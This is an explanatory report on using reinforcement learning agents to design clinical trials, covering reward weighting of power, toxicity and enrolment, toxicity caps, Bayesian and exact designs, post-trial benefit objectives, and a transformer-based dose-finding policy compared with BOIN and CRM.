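# Reinforcement learning agents for clinical trial design: uses and safety concerns

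## What a trial protocol decides and what a learning agent does

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers give people a drug, device or other treatment and measure what happens to them. Before anyone enrols, the researchers write a protocol that sets who may enter the trial, what participants receive, what staff measure and how statisticians analyse the results. An ethics committee reviews the protocol, and if the trial tests a new drug, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it too.

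Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, makes choices, receives a score for them, and learns over many attempts to make choices that score higher. Trial design is a natural area in which to try this method because a protocol is largely a collection of choices, and a computer can simulate thousands of trials in less time than a hospital needs to enrol one patient. However, the agent learns only to raise its score, and a design can score highly without being a good or safe trial.

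### Phases and the parts of a protocol

A new drug normally passes through three phases of trials before approval. In Phase I, researchers give it to typically 20 to 100 people, mainly to learn how much they can tolerate. Most are healthy volunteers, though cancer trials usually enrol patients because many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people. In Phase II, researchers give the drug to perhaps 100 to 300 people who have the disease, to look for signs that it works and narrow down the dose. In Phase III, they randomly assign several hundred to several thousand patients to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. These sizes come from *Artificial Clinic Intelligence (ACI)* (2025), a paper on software for trial planning, and real trials often fall outside them.

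STRIVE-ON, a phase III trial, shows what a protocol contains. It compares an intravenous form of the drug nimodipine with the oral form in patients whose burst aneurysm has bled around the brain. The eligibility criteria set out who may enter the trial. The dosing section covers how much of the drug patients get and what staff should do when someone needs less. The endpoints are the measured outcomes used to judge the treatments. The main one concerns dangerously low blood pressure, and a secondary one is a disability score. Many trials rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood value in place of survival, because it can be measured sooner than the outcome that matters to patients.

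The protocol also sets the sample size, the number of people the trial will enrol. It may schedule interim analyses, in which a statistician examines the results partway through. Stopping rules, fixed in advance, define which interim results should end the trial early. A trial may stop for harm, for clear benefit, or for futility, when continuing has little chance of showing an effect.

Sample size depends on how often the designers are willing to be wrong. Suppose the existing treatment helps 20% of patients, and researchers give a new one to 20 people and agree to call it better if at least 8 respond. If the new treatment is no better, about 3% of such trials will still reach 8 responses by luck. Concluding that an ineffective treatment works is a type I error. If the new treatment helps 40% of patients, twice as many as the existing one, the trial will reach 8 responses only 58% of the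 time and miss the improvement the other 42%. The probability of detecting a real effect, here 58%, is the trial's power.

The researchers could lower the threshold to 7 responses. That raises power to 75%, but it also raises the type I error to nearly 9%. Or they could enrol 40 people and require 13 responses, which gives a type I error of about 4% and power of 87%. By convention, trialists keep the type I error to 5% or less and aim for power of 80% or 90%, and meeting both targets takes more patients. The calculation also depends on a guess about how well the treatment works. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (2025) covers 50 trials, nine of which had ended early. Twenty-five of the 50 found a statistically significant benefit, though some of the others surely tested treatments that do not work.

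### How an agent learns from a simulated trial

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic terms of reinforcement learning. At each decision time, the agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward over a whole run.

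A phase I cancer trial fits this description well, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Pharma for Personalized Sequential Decision-Making*, write one out in these terms. Doctors treat patients in small cohorts, usually of three, starting at the lowest dose. They watch for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), side effects severe enough to count against raising the dose. The aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose whose probability of a DLT is closest to a preset acceptable level. The state is the record so far: how many patients have received each dose and how many had a DLT. The action is to raise the dose, hold it or lower it for the next cohort. For the reward, Li and colleagues use

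R = −|θ − p̂|

where θ is the acceptable DLT rate and p̂ is the estimated rate at the dose the cohort has just received. A perfect score is zero, and the reward falls as the dose strays from the target in either direction.

Here is one invented trial of 18 patients with θ set at 25%.

| Cohort | Dose level | DLTs in cohort | Estimated DLT rate at that dose | Reward | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
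| 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0% | −0.25 | raise |
| 2 | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0% | −0.25 | raise |
| 3 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 33% | −0.08 | hold |
| 4 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 17% (1 of 6) | −0.08 | raise |
| 5 | 4 | 2 of 3 | 67% | −0.42 | lower |
| 6 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 22% (2 of 9) | −0.03 | end; choose level 3 |

The rewards add up to −1.11. One complete run from first cohort to last is an episode. The patients and their outcomes are generated by a program called a simulator, which produces DLTs at random with a probability that the programmer has set for each dose. The agent has no access to those probabilities. When the episode ends, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy slightly and the simulator starts another trial, perhaps of a drug with a different pattern of side effects. Training can continue for many thousands of episodes.

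The agent needs many episodes because the outcome of any one depends partly on luck. Cohort 5 did badly, but raising the dose was reasonable because only one patient in six had had a DLT, below the target of one in four. With better luck, all three patients in cohort 5 would have been fine. Many algorithms therefore estimate what Gazi and colleagues write as Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it takes action a now and then follows its policy. After enough episodes, the estimate for "raise the dose after one DLT in six patients" reflects the average drug in the simulator rather than the luck of one cohort.

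To get those estimates, the agent must also try actions that look inferior, because otherwise it can't find out whether they are. In the simplest method, which Li and colleagues describe, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. This takes some computing time when the patients are simulated, but with real patients it would mean giving a sick person a randomly chosen dose.

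That is one reason trial designers need a simulator. Another is that the agent needs many attempts to learn. Gazi and colleagues observe that the well-known successes of deep reinforcement learning came where the agent could practise at length, on the real task or in a faithful copy of it, and where the task then stayed much the same. Their example is an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, which for that agent was the real task. By contrast, a phase I trial happens once, with a few dozen people, and the simulator is built on its programmer's assumptions about them. If every simulated drug becomes more toxic as the dose rises, the agent gets no practice with a drug whose side effects follow a different pattern.

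### Designing a trial, running one and treating patients

The same mathematics turns up in three kinds of system that do quite different jobs, and people often confuse them.

An agent that edits a protocol works before the trial starts. The state is the draft protocol, and an action is a change to the draft, such as loosening an eligibility criterion. The reward often depends on an outcome predictor, a model trained on past trials that estimates the probability that a protocol succeeds. A January 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, lists several such predictors, including HINT, which combines data on the drug molecule, the disease and the eligibility criteria. The agent's output is text that people can read, debate and reject before any patient enrols.

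A learned rule inside the protocol acts while the trial is running. The dose-finding policy above would be one if doctors used it on real cohorts. Another kind changes the share of patients sent to each treatment as results come in, which is called response-adaptive allocation. Trials with such rules are adaptive designs, in which later steps depend on earlier results according to rules the protocol fixes in advance. Some learned rules are trained entirely in a simulator and don't change during the trial. Others keep learning from the trial's own participants, like the bandit algorithms that Li and colleagues discuss, which repeatedly choose among treatments whose effects are unknown. In both cases, reviewers approve the rule before they know which choices it will make, because those choices depend on patients who haven't been treated yet.

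This report does not cover systems that choose treatment in ordinary care. In an example from Li and colleagues, such a system picks a drug to shrink an early-stage tumour before surgery, then a drug and a number of cycles afterwards. The reward is how long the patient lives without the disease returning. Statisticians call such a plan a dynamic treatment regime. These regimes can be confused with trial design because researchers often learn them from trial data and then test them in new trials. Gazi and colleagues cite recent trials of phone apps in which an agent decides when to send someone a health prompt. The agent is the treatment under test in those trials, and people may have written the entire protocol in the usual way. A treatment system is also meant to benefit the individual patient, whereas a trial has to produce a trustworthy answer about a treatment.

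In *Clinical Trials as Continuously Learning Systems* (2026), Mihaela van der Schaar proposes combining trial design and conduct through a set of cooperating agents that would work on simulated patients and trial populations throughout a drug's development, before and during its trials. This framework, which is for others to build and test, would make it much harder to distinguish a protocol being edited from one being run.

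### Why sponsors want help

Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large firms from 2006 to 2022 and counted 274 FDA approvals. Success rates averaged 14.3% per firm and ranged from about 8% to 23%. The paper also cites a lower estimate, 7.9%, from an analysis of 1,779 companies of all sizes between 2011 and 2020. In that analysis, phase II had the lowest success rate, with only 28.9% of drug programmes advancing to phase III.

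A better protocol may not prevent many of these failures. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled published figures going back to 1963 and found an average failure rate of about 91% for the 2010s. It attributed 77% of failures to biological reasons, mostly drugs that did not work well enough or were not safe. A drug that does not work ought to fail, whatever the protocol. But a useful drug can also appear not to work if it is tested at the wrong dose or in the wrong patients, both of which the protocol controls. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in tracing failures back to the laboratory. A critical letter questioned them about the role of decisions in clinical development. Their reply, *Six decades of evidence* (2026), says that the evidence the letter cites does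 not show such decisions to be the main cause of efficacy failures. That is fair, but a tally of recorded reasons cannot rule out that they are.

Enrolment is a more promising target. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, traced 347 trials that ethics committees in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. Of these, 108 (31%) ended early. Forty-nine, or one in seven of all the trials, ended because too few people joined. Another 23 stopped for futility, harm or benefit, which are the reasons trials have stopping rules. Among trials approved in 2000–2003, 28% ended early, so the rate had not improved by 2016.

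Registry data give a lower figure. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* (Rivera, Bantayan and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,191 heart and circulation trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2000 and early 2025 and found that 11.5% had terminated early. Low recruitment was a stated reason for 43% of those. The gap is partly due to different definitions. Speich and colleagues counted any trial that enrolled less than 90% of its planned number as discontinued, while Rivera and colleagues used the status that investigators had entered in the registry. Neither study shows how many of these discontinuations a different protocol would have prevented.

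Sponsors can also change a protocol after approval, through amendments. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed 950 protocols from 16 drug companies and contract research firms for the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. At least one amendment was made to 76% of the protocols, up from 57% in 2015, and the mean was 3.3 per protocol. An amendment took an average of 260 days from when someone saw the need for a change to the last approval. The sample includes trials from the pandemic, when amendments were more common.

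Publicly funded trials change just as much. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research and found 846 changes of method across 90 of them. Eligibility criteria changed most often (225 times), then outcomes (190). STRIVE-ON was on its fifth amendment when its investigators published *Description of STRIVE-ON Study Protocol* (2025). They say that the original endpoints relied on an impractical way of assessing low blood pressure and were "extremely poorly defined", and that the first two amendments fixed this before any patient enrolled.

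An agent that caught such faults in the draft would be useful, but only to a limited extent. Getz and colleagues class 77% of amendments as unavoidable, with requests from regulators and changes of strategy as the leading causes. A better first draft might have prevented some of those requests. But 348 of the 846 changes that Mott and colleagues counted were clarifications, and a careful editor could have made many of them without machine learning.

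The usual cost estimates for a protocol amendment come from an earlier Tufts study, from 2016. According to a summary by the information company Clarivate, the median direct cost was $141,000 in a phase II trial and $535,000 in a phase III trial, and the researchers thought the full phase III cost was probably three to four times higher. The estimates are based on 52 protocols from seven companies, as Applied Clinical Trials reported, and Medidata Solutions, which sells clinical trial software, paid for part of the work. Mott and colleagues still cited these estimates in May 2026, and noted that nobody has produced an equivalent for the UK.

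## Building a reward from efficacy, safety and enrolment

A sponsor wants a trial that detects a real benefit, harms few participants and fills on time. These aims often conflict. A higher dose usually makes a benefit easier to detect, but it also causes more side effects. Looser eligibility criteria speed up enrolment but may let in frailer patients. An agent can't trade these aims off until someone combines them into a single number, and how they are combined largely determines which protocol the agent recommends.

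### A weighted reward

An agent that edits protocols makes a set number of changes to a draft, and a simulator then runs the finished design several thousand times to estimate the reward. The task is a sequence of decisions because the changes interact. For example, whether to admit patients with weak kidneys depends on the dose. Trying every combination is rarely practical, since a protocol with ten choices and five options for each has nearly ten million versions.

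The simplest reward is a weighted sum:

R = wE × P − wS × T + wN × N

P is the trial's power, T is the share of patients who have a serious toxicity, and N is the probability of enrolling the planned number of patients on time. People choose the weights wE, wS and wN before training starts. The table shows the rewards for three invented designs under different weights, written as (wE, wS, wN).

| Design | P | T | N | R with (1, 1, 1) | R with (1, 3, 1) | R with (1, 10, 1) |
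|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.05 | **0.70** |
| B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.38 | **1.14** | 0.30 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 | **1.53** | 1.03 | −0.72 |

### Why the weights are ethical judgments

With every weight at 1, design C scores highest, although one in four of its patients has a serious toxicity. Compared with B, it gains 0.08 from power and 0.20 from enrolment, and loses 0.13 for toxicity. In a trial of 400 people, that 0.13 means 52 more people with a serious toxicity. Equal weights are not a neutral starting point, because they let one more percentage point of power offset one more patient in every hundred with a serious toxicity.

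Design B scores highest if wS is raised to 3, and design A scores highest if it is raised to 10. The top design changes at weights of about 2.2 and 4.3. Trial data can show that 12% of patients on design B would have a serious toxicity, but not which weight is correct. How much power would justify that toxicity rate depends on whose interests count, and by how much. The participants bear the toxicity, while the extra power mostly benefits the sponsor and people who fall ill later.

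The number of those later patients varies widely between diseases. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, contrasts coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, with Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder that affects fewer than 50 newborns there. Randomising hundreds or thousands of patients may be reasonable for coronary artery disease, but Berry considers any randomisation unethical for Tay–Sachs. On that view, wE should be much larger relative to wS for a common disease than for a very rare one.

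Doctors already supply numbers of this kind for some trial designs. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes one such design, a dose-finding method called EffTox. It assigns 100 to a patient who benefits without toxicity and 0 to one who has toxicity without benefit. Doctors then rate the outcomes in between, "both" and "neither". In an invented example, a low dose gives 30% of patients benefit alone, 5% both, 5% toxicity alone and 60% neither. A high dose gives 40%, 20%, 15% and 25%. If a doctor rates "both" at 60 and "neither" at 50, the low dose averages 63 and the high dose 64.5. If the same doctor rates "neither" at 60, the low dose scores higher, at 69 to 67. The choice of dose in this example therefore depends on how bad the doctor thinks it is for treatment to leave a patient unchanged.

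Conventional trials involve similar judgments, though they are harder to see. Sokolova and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to missing a treatment that works and a penalty of K to accepting one that doesn't. The rule with the lowest average penalty is to accept a treatment only when the probability that it is ineffective is below 1/(1 + K). Requiring a probability below 5% therefore means treating a false acceptance as at least 19 times as bad as a missed treatment. The type I error rate is a different quantity, calculated on the assumption that the treatment doesn't work. But for simple trials, Sokolova and colleagues show that the usual error rates and target effect imply a set of penalties and a prior belief about the drug.

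Regulators have mostly avoided quantifying the trade-off between benefits and risks. Duke University's *Structured benefit risk assessment meeting summary* (2020) describes the FDA's framework for weighing them as structured but qualitative. In January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which start from a stated prior belief about the treatment and update it as results arrive. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that sponsors may calibrate such a trial to something other than its type I error, such as the probability of a correct decision, if the FDA agrees. The draft also allows criteria that weigh the consequences of approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one, but Witold (2026) complains in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* that it spends only a paragraph on them. A commenter on that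 blog post adds that the sponsor and the agency would have to agree on how to value those consequences, which they have almost no practice doing.

### Penalties and constraints

The penalty wS × T lowers a toxic design's score, but enough power or enrolment can make up the loss. Even with wS at 10, a design with perfect power, certain enrolment and B's 12% toxicity would score 0.80 and beat A, which scores 0.70. A still larger weight would prevent that, but it would also favour trials of doses too low to have any effect. With wS at 20, A scores 0.20, while such a trial would score 0.55 if it enrolled as well as A, caused no toxicity and had a 5% chance of a positive result by luck.

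A constraint removes every design that breaks a limit, however good its power or enrolment, and the agent picks the highest-scoring design that remains. With all the weights at 1, a cap of 0.15 on T excludes C, and the agent picks B. With a cap of 0.10, only A is left. Choosing between these caps is as much an ethical judgment as choosing a weight, but an ethics committee can discuss a limit on toxicity without first deciding how many percentage points of power a reduction in toxicity is worth.

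Below the cap, only the penalty weight discourages toxicity. With a cap of 15% and a low weight, an agent would raise toxicity from 5% to 14% for a modest gain in power, so it makes sense to use a penalty and a cap together.

Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, does this in simulated dose-finding trials. The reward for a whole trial is

R = (+1 or −1) − 0.05 × D

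where D is the number of DLTs. The first term is +1 if the trial picks the right dose, or correctly finds that no dose is safe, and −1 if it gets this wrong. A right answer is therefore worth 2 points more than a wrong one, the same as 40 DLTs, and the smallest of these trials has only 24 patients. Put another way, the agent gains by accepting one more DLT whenever this raises the probability of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. The penalty did reduce DLTs in Yuan's simulations, at some cost in accuracy.

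Yuan's cap applies only at the end of the trial, when a fixed statistical rule that the agent can't alter picks the final dose and excludes any dose whose estimated DLT rate is more than five percentage points above the target. This helps to protect later patients from a toxic recommendation, but it doesn't limit the doses participants receive during the trial. EffTox applies its constraint each time it chooses a dose. It first rules out any dose that the results so far don't show, with the required confidence, to be both safe enough and effective enough, then compares the average values of the rest.

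In the weighted reward, T is an average over many simulated trials, so individual trials can exceed a cap on T even when the average is below it. Suppose each of 40 patients has a 12% risk of a serious toxicity. The expected share is below a cap of 15%, but in about one such trial in five, more than 15% of the patients will have one by chance. With 400 patients, this happens in about 3% of trials.

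Toxicity can also exceed the limit for reasons other than chance. A dosing policy might cause serious toxicity in 5% of patients with each of four drugs and 40% with a fifth. Its average across the five drugs is 12%, so it meets the limit despite the risk to patients who receive the fifth drug. The simulator may also underestimate the risk for real patients. Designers can use a stricter constraint, such as allowing no more than one simulated trial in 20 to exceed the limit. The real trial would still need stopping rules based on observed toxicities.

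### Delayed rewards, and why enrolment is easier to score

When an agent makes 20 changes to a draft and then receives a reward of 1.38, the reward doesn't show which changes helped. Training overcomes this problem, called delayed reward, mainly by repetition, since drafts containing a helpful change will score higher on average over thousands of episodes. Designers can also give part of the reward sooner. Yuan subtracts the 0.05 when each DLT occurs, so only the part of the reward that depends on the final dose is delayed.

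Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number such as 0.9 for each step of delay, so a reward 20 steps away counts for 12% of its original value. Li and colleagues explain that discounting keeps the total reward finite when a task has no fixed end. A trial does have an end, and Yuan's agent does not discount rewards. Discounting in a trial would make a toxicity in the last cohort count for less than the same toxicity in the first.

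Outcomes in real patients take weeks or years to observe. Li and colleagues give 28 days as an example of how long doctors watch for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), while a survival endpoint may take years. A surrogate endpoint shortens the wait, but then the reward depends on how well the surrogate predicts what matters to patients. Enrolment is among the easiest things to score. A trial team can count participants each week, and completed trials leave enrolment records whether or not their drugs worked, so a designer can compare predicted with actual enrolment in hundreds of past trials.

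Benefit is hard to score even after a patient's outcome is known, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Klein, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers usually evaluate adaptive designs on simulated data.

Power, like sample size, also depends on a guess about how well the treatment works. In an example from Sokolova and colleagues, a blood pressure trial with about 190 patients per group has 90% power if the drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than standard care, but only about 50% if the real difference is 3 mmHg. Whoever builds the simulator must choose the assumed difference, and P rises or falls with it. The formula may therefore add an N based on records to a P based largely on hope, and the agent cannot tell which is better supported.

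### From exact solutions to neural networks

Statisticians were treating trials as decision problems long before machine learning. In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way to choose between two treatments with unknown success rates. The next patient would get each treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one. Suppose all success rates seemed equally likely at the start, one patient has recovered on treatment 1, and nobody has tried treatment 2. The next patient then gets treatment 1 with a probability of two thirds. Thompson's motive, which Sokolova and colleagues quote, was "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

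Thompson's rule is sensible, but it doesn't maximise a stated reward. Backward induction does, by working back from the last patient to the first. Berry illustrates the problem with a four-patient trial that aims for as many successes as possible. Suppose treatment 1 has succeeded once and failed once, and nobody has tried treatment 2. Each then has an estimated success rate of 50%.

- Patient 4 is the last, so the best choice is whichever treatment has the higher estimate by then.
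- If patient 3 gets treatment 2, its estimate will move to 67% or 33%. Patient 4 can then have the better of that and treatment 1's 50%, which averages 58%.
- If patient 3 gets treatment 1 again, its estimate will move only to 60% or 40%, and patient 4's average is 55%.

Patient 3 should therefore get treatment 2, which improves patient 4's chances without changing patient 3's own. Over the whole trial, the best plan has an average success rate of 56%, compared with 50% for any plan that ignores the results as they come in. Trialists have rarely used optimal plans like this one. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, name the loss of statistical power as a major reason.

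The same method can be used to decide when to stop a trial. The designer assigns one loss to a type I error and another to missing a real effect, then uses backward induction to find the stopping rule with the lowest expected loss. According to *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021), Roger Lewis and Donald Berry showed in 1994 that designers could keep the type I error at an acceptable level by tuning those losses. In *Bayesian decision-theoretic group sequential clinical trial design* (2007), Lewis, Lipsky and Berry argue that the decision to stop should weigh the value of the information from more patients against the costs of enrolling them. They point out that the most common statistical plans for interim analyses do not make this comparison.

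Even an exactly optimal design can perform poorly if its reward is badly chosen. Sokolova and colleagues solved a two-treatment trial exactly, with a reward for choosing the better treatment and a small penalty for each pair of patients enrolled. The optimal rule needed an average of 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for more usual designs. But when the new treatment raised the success rate from 30% to 55%, the trial declared it superior only 18% of the time, compared with 95% for a conventional trial. Sokolova and colleagues then changed the reward so that a benefit counted only if the evidence was strong enough to declare it. Power rose to 70%, but the type I error rate reached 12% or more because nothing in the reward limited it.

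Solving the problem exactly also becomes impossible as it grows, because the computer needs an entry for every possible record of successes and failures. With up to 100 patients, there are about 4.6 million such records for two treatments, which is easy for a modern computer, but more than 4 quadrillion for six. Patients' ages, test results and delayed outcomes increase the number further, and nobody could list every possible draft of a written protocol.

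Researchers turned to neural networks for problems of this size because a network doesn't need an entry for every case. After training on some records, it can estimate the value of a new one or pick an action for it. Yuan's network, for instance, is a single policy for trials with four, six, eight or ten dose levels. However, nobody can guarantee that the result is the best possible. Li and colleagues describe one form of Q-learning as backward induction with a fitted model in place of the table, and warn that an error in the model for the last stage can carry back to the first. For a small trial of two treatments, the exact method is still the better choice.

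### Rewarding what happens after the trial

A drug can succeed in a trial with high power and still do little good, for example if doctors don't know which patients to give it to. Klein and colleagues therefore propose two objectives based on what happens to patients after the trial. They call one of them post-trial mean benefit (PTMB):

PTMB(α) = max over ρ of E[ η(D) × V(ρ(D)) + (1 − η(D)) × V₀ ]

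subject to Pr( η(D) = 1 | τ < 0 ) ≤ ε

Here α is the rule for enrolling patients and assigning them to treatments, and D is the trial's data. The test result η(D) is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. The planning method ρ uses the data to produce a rule for who should get the drug after approval. V(ρ(D)) is the average outcome in the target population if doctors follow that rule, and V₀ is the average outcome on existing treatment. E is the average over the possible results of the trial. The second line limits the probability of a positive test to ε, usually 5%, when the drug's average effect τ is negative. Because this limit is a constraint, it cannot be relaxed in exchange for greater benefit to later patients.

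Post-trial fairness (PTF) replaces the population average with the result for the worst-off group, under the same limit:

PTF(α) = max over ρ of min over s of E[ η(D) × Vₛ(ρ(D)) + (1 − η(D)) × V₀,ₛ ]

The letter s stands for a group that the designers have named in advance, for example by sex or race.

The two objectives can favour different trials. For example, half of all patients with a hypothetical disease recover on existing treatment, and a minority group makes up a tenth of the patients. Trial X has an 80% chance of success and would lead to a treatment rule under which 62% of the majority and 42% of the minority recover. Trial Y has a 90% chance of success and would lead to 56% recovery in both groups. A sponsor who wants approval should choose Y. X has the higher PTMB (0.58 against 0.55) because its rule does more good on average, but Y has the higher PTF (0.55 against 0.44) because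 X's rule leaves the minority worse off than existing treatment does.

Klein and colleagues consider finding the best α intractable for either objective, because the treatment rule depends on data that the trial has yet to collect. As an approximation, they propose a two-stage trial in which an ordinary randomised first stage supplies the test. They tried it on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe dose range, and counted a simulated patient as a success if the trial assigned the dose category that had suited the real patient. With 400 patients, their best version reached a PTF of 0.57, compared with 0.46 for a conventional randomised trial. The gain in PTMB was smaller, at 0.76 compared with 0.72.

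A comparison design, which chose nearly all its patients for what the model could learn from them, led to almost as good a treatment rule but passed the test in only about a fifth of runs. Its PTMB was 0.70, lower than the conventional trial's. Its success rate is a rough estimate, but it illustrates why the objective includes the test.

Neither formula has a term for outcomes among the trial's own participants, so a toxicity during the trial does not count against the design unless the designers add a penalty or a cap. Berry describes an older approach, the "patient horizon", which aims to maximise successes among participants and later patients together. The statisticians Anscombe and Colton introduced the idea independently.

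One weakness of PTF is that it compares how well groups end up, not how much they gain. If one group is much sicker than the rest from the start, it may be the worst-off under every design, and then the other groups' outcomes don't affect the score. Both objectives are also harder to score than power because they depend on the outcomes of patients treated after the trial. During training, the simulator has to generate those patients too.

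## Learned rules for choosing doses

Choosing doses in a phase I cancer trial is a narrower task than planning for patients after approval, and it is much easier to score. The trial is a series of perhaps a dozen similar decisions, and in a simulation the programmer knows which dose was right. Statisticians already have good rules for choosing doses, so a learned rule is useful only if it improves on them.

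### Conventional rules

Choosing a dose is difficult mainly because small trials provide little information. If a dose causes dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in 25% of patients, a group of nine will have at most one DLT about 30% of the time and four or more about 17% of the time. A dose that is exactly on target can therefore look very safe or quite toxic. *Optimal Adaptive Allocation using Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dose-Finding Studies*, a doctoral thesis (Matsuura, 2023), cites a comparison of established designs across eight typical toxicity patterns. On average, the designs found the right dose in fewer than half of the simulated trials.

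The simplest common rule, the 3+3 design, bases each dose decision on the number of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in the current cohort and makes little use of earlier results. It is easy to follow but tends to select too low a dose. Two DLTs among three patients can end the trial early, and at a dose with a true DLT rate of 25%, about 16% of three-patient cohorts will have two or more by chance.

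The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses every result so far. Before the trial, the designers write down a guess at the DLT rate for each dose. For six doses, Matsuura's version starts from 6%, 14%, 25%, 38%, 50% and 62%. The method then estimates a single exponent and raises each guess to that power. The exponent starts at about 1, and more DLTs than expected push it down. At 0.8, the estimate for level 2 rises from 14% to 21% and the estimate for level 3 from 25% to 33%. With a target of 25%, the next cohort would then get level 2 instead of level 3. Each result changes the estimates for every dose, including doses nobody has taken yet. This uses scarce data efficiently if the guessed curve has roughly the right shape, but the estimates are misleading if it doesn't.

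In the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), most of the calculation happens before the trial. The designers choose one DLT rate that is clearly too low and another that is clearly too high, usually 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, and a formula turns these into two boundaries. For a target of 25%, the boundaries are about 20% and 30%. The next cohort moves up one dose level if the observed DLT rate at the current dose is below the lower boundary, moves down one if it is above the upper boundary, and otherwise gets the same dose. With a 25% target, the dose therefore goes up after one DLT in six patients, stays the same after two in nine, and goes down after two in six. A separate safety rule removes doses that are very probably too toxic. All the rules fit in a small table that a nurse or an ethics committee can check by hand.

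### How Yuan's policy picks a dose

Yuan replaces the boundaries with a neural network. The network's input is the trial's record, written as a list with one entry, called a token, for each dose. A token holds four numbers: the dose's position on a scale from 0 to 1, how many patients have received it, how many of them had a DLT, and a 1 if it is the current dose or a 0 if it isn't. Suppose that in a trial with four doses, three patients have taken level 1 and three have taken level 2, all without a DLT. Six have taken level 3, with one DLT, and three have just taken level 4, with two DLTs. The tokens are then (0, 3, 0, 0), (0.33, 3, 0, 0), (0.67, 6, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2, 1).

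A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, processes the tokens. It accepts lists of different lengths, so one policy can serve trials with different numbers of doses. A further step combines the tokens into a fixed-size summary, giving some doses more weight than others. The weights depend on the target, the planned sample size, the number of patients treated so far and a few other facts about the trial, so the same two DLTs can lead to different decisions early and late in the trial. Yuan points out that the weights are not probabilities that a dose is the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). A doctor can't read them as evidence for one dose over another.

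The network uses the summary to assign a probability to each of three actions: lowering the dose, keeping it or raising it. It cannot go above the highest dose. Lowering the dose from the lowest level means stopping the trial and recommending no dose.

Yuan trains the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that Matsuura also chose. The computer runs 256 simulated trials using the network's current action probabilities and records every state, action and reward. A second output of the network predicts how much reward is still to come from each state. If an action, such as raising the dose, led to more reward than predicted, PPO makes it more likely in similar states, and if it led to less, PPO makes it less likely.

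PPO also limits the size of each adjustment. If the network raised the dose 50% of the time in some state, one batch might increase that to about 60%, but PPO would then allow no further increase from that batch, however well its trials went. Without such a limit, a few lucky escalations among 256 trials could distort the whole policy. The computer then simulates 256 new trials and repeats the process. Yuan's long runs did this 3,300 times, for a total of about 845,000 simulated trials. Every simulated drug becomes more toxic as the dose rises, and in 10% of cases even the lowest dose is too toxic. Planned enrollment is six patients per dose level, ranging from 24 patients for four doses to 60 for ten.

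Once enrolment is complete, a fixed rule picks the final dose instead of the network. It first uses a standard statistical method to correct any DLT rates that fall as the dose rises. If one of three patients had a DLT at level 2 but only one of six at level 3, the method pools them and gives both doses a rate of two in nine, or 22%. The rule then picks the dose whose rate is closest to the target. In this example the two doses are tied, and if the target is 25%, the rule picks the higher one because their rate is below the target. An earlier version broke ties differently, and Yuan attributes most of an improvement of about 10 percentage points in correct selection to the change. That improvement is larger than the difference between any two dosing methods in the study, so one line that Yuan wrote by hand affected accuracy more than the choice between a network and a conventional design.

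### What the toxicity penalty changes

Yuan tested the policies on 5,000 new simulated trials and ran the conventional designs with the same rule for choosing the final dose. Each range in the table spans the results for two training speeds, each averaged over five training runs. An unsafe dose is one whose true DLT rate is above the target.

| Method | Correct selection | Patients at unsafe doses | DLTs per trial | Trials stopped wrongly |
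|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, penalty of 0.05 per DLT | 56.1–56.8% | 17.7–19.1% | 6.5–7.0 | 2.1–3.5% |
| Learned, no penalty | 59.5–60.5% | 31.6–35.8% | 9.1–9.8 | 0.4–0.8% |
| BOIN | 58.8% | 28.0% | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| CRM | 59.6% | 28.5% | 8.4 | 0.8% |

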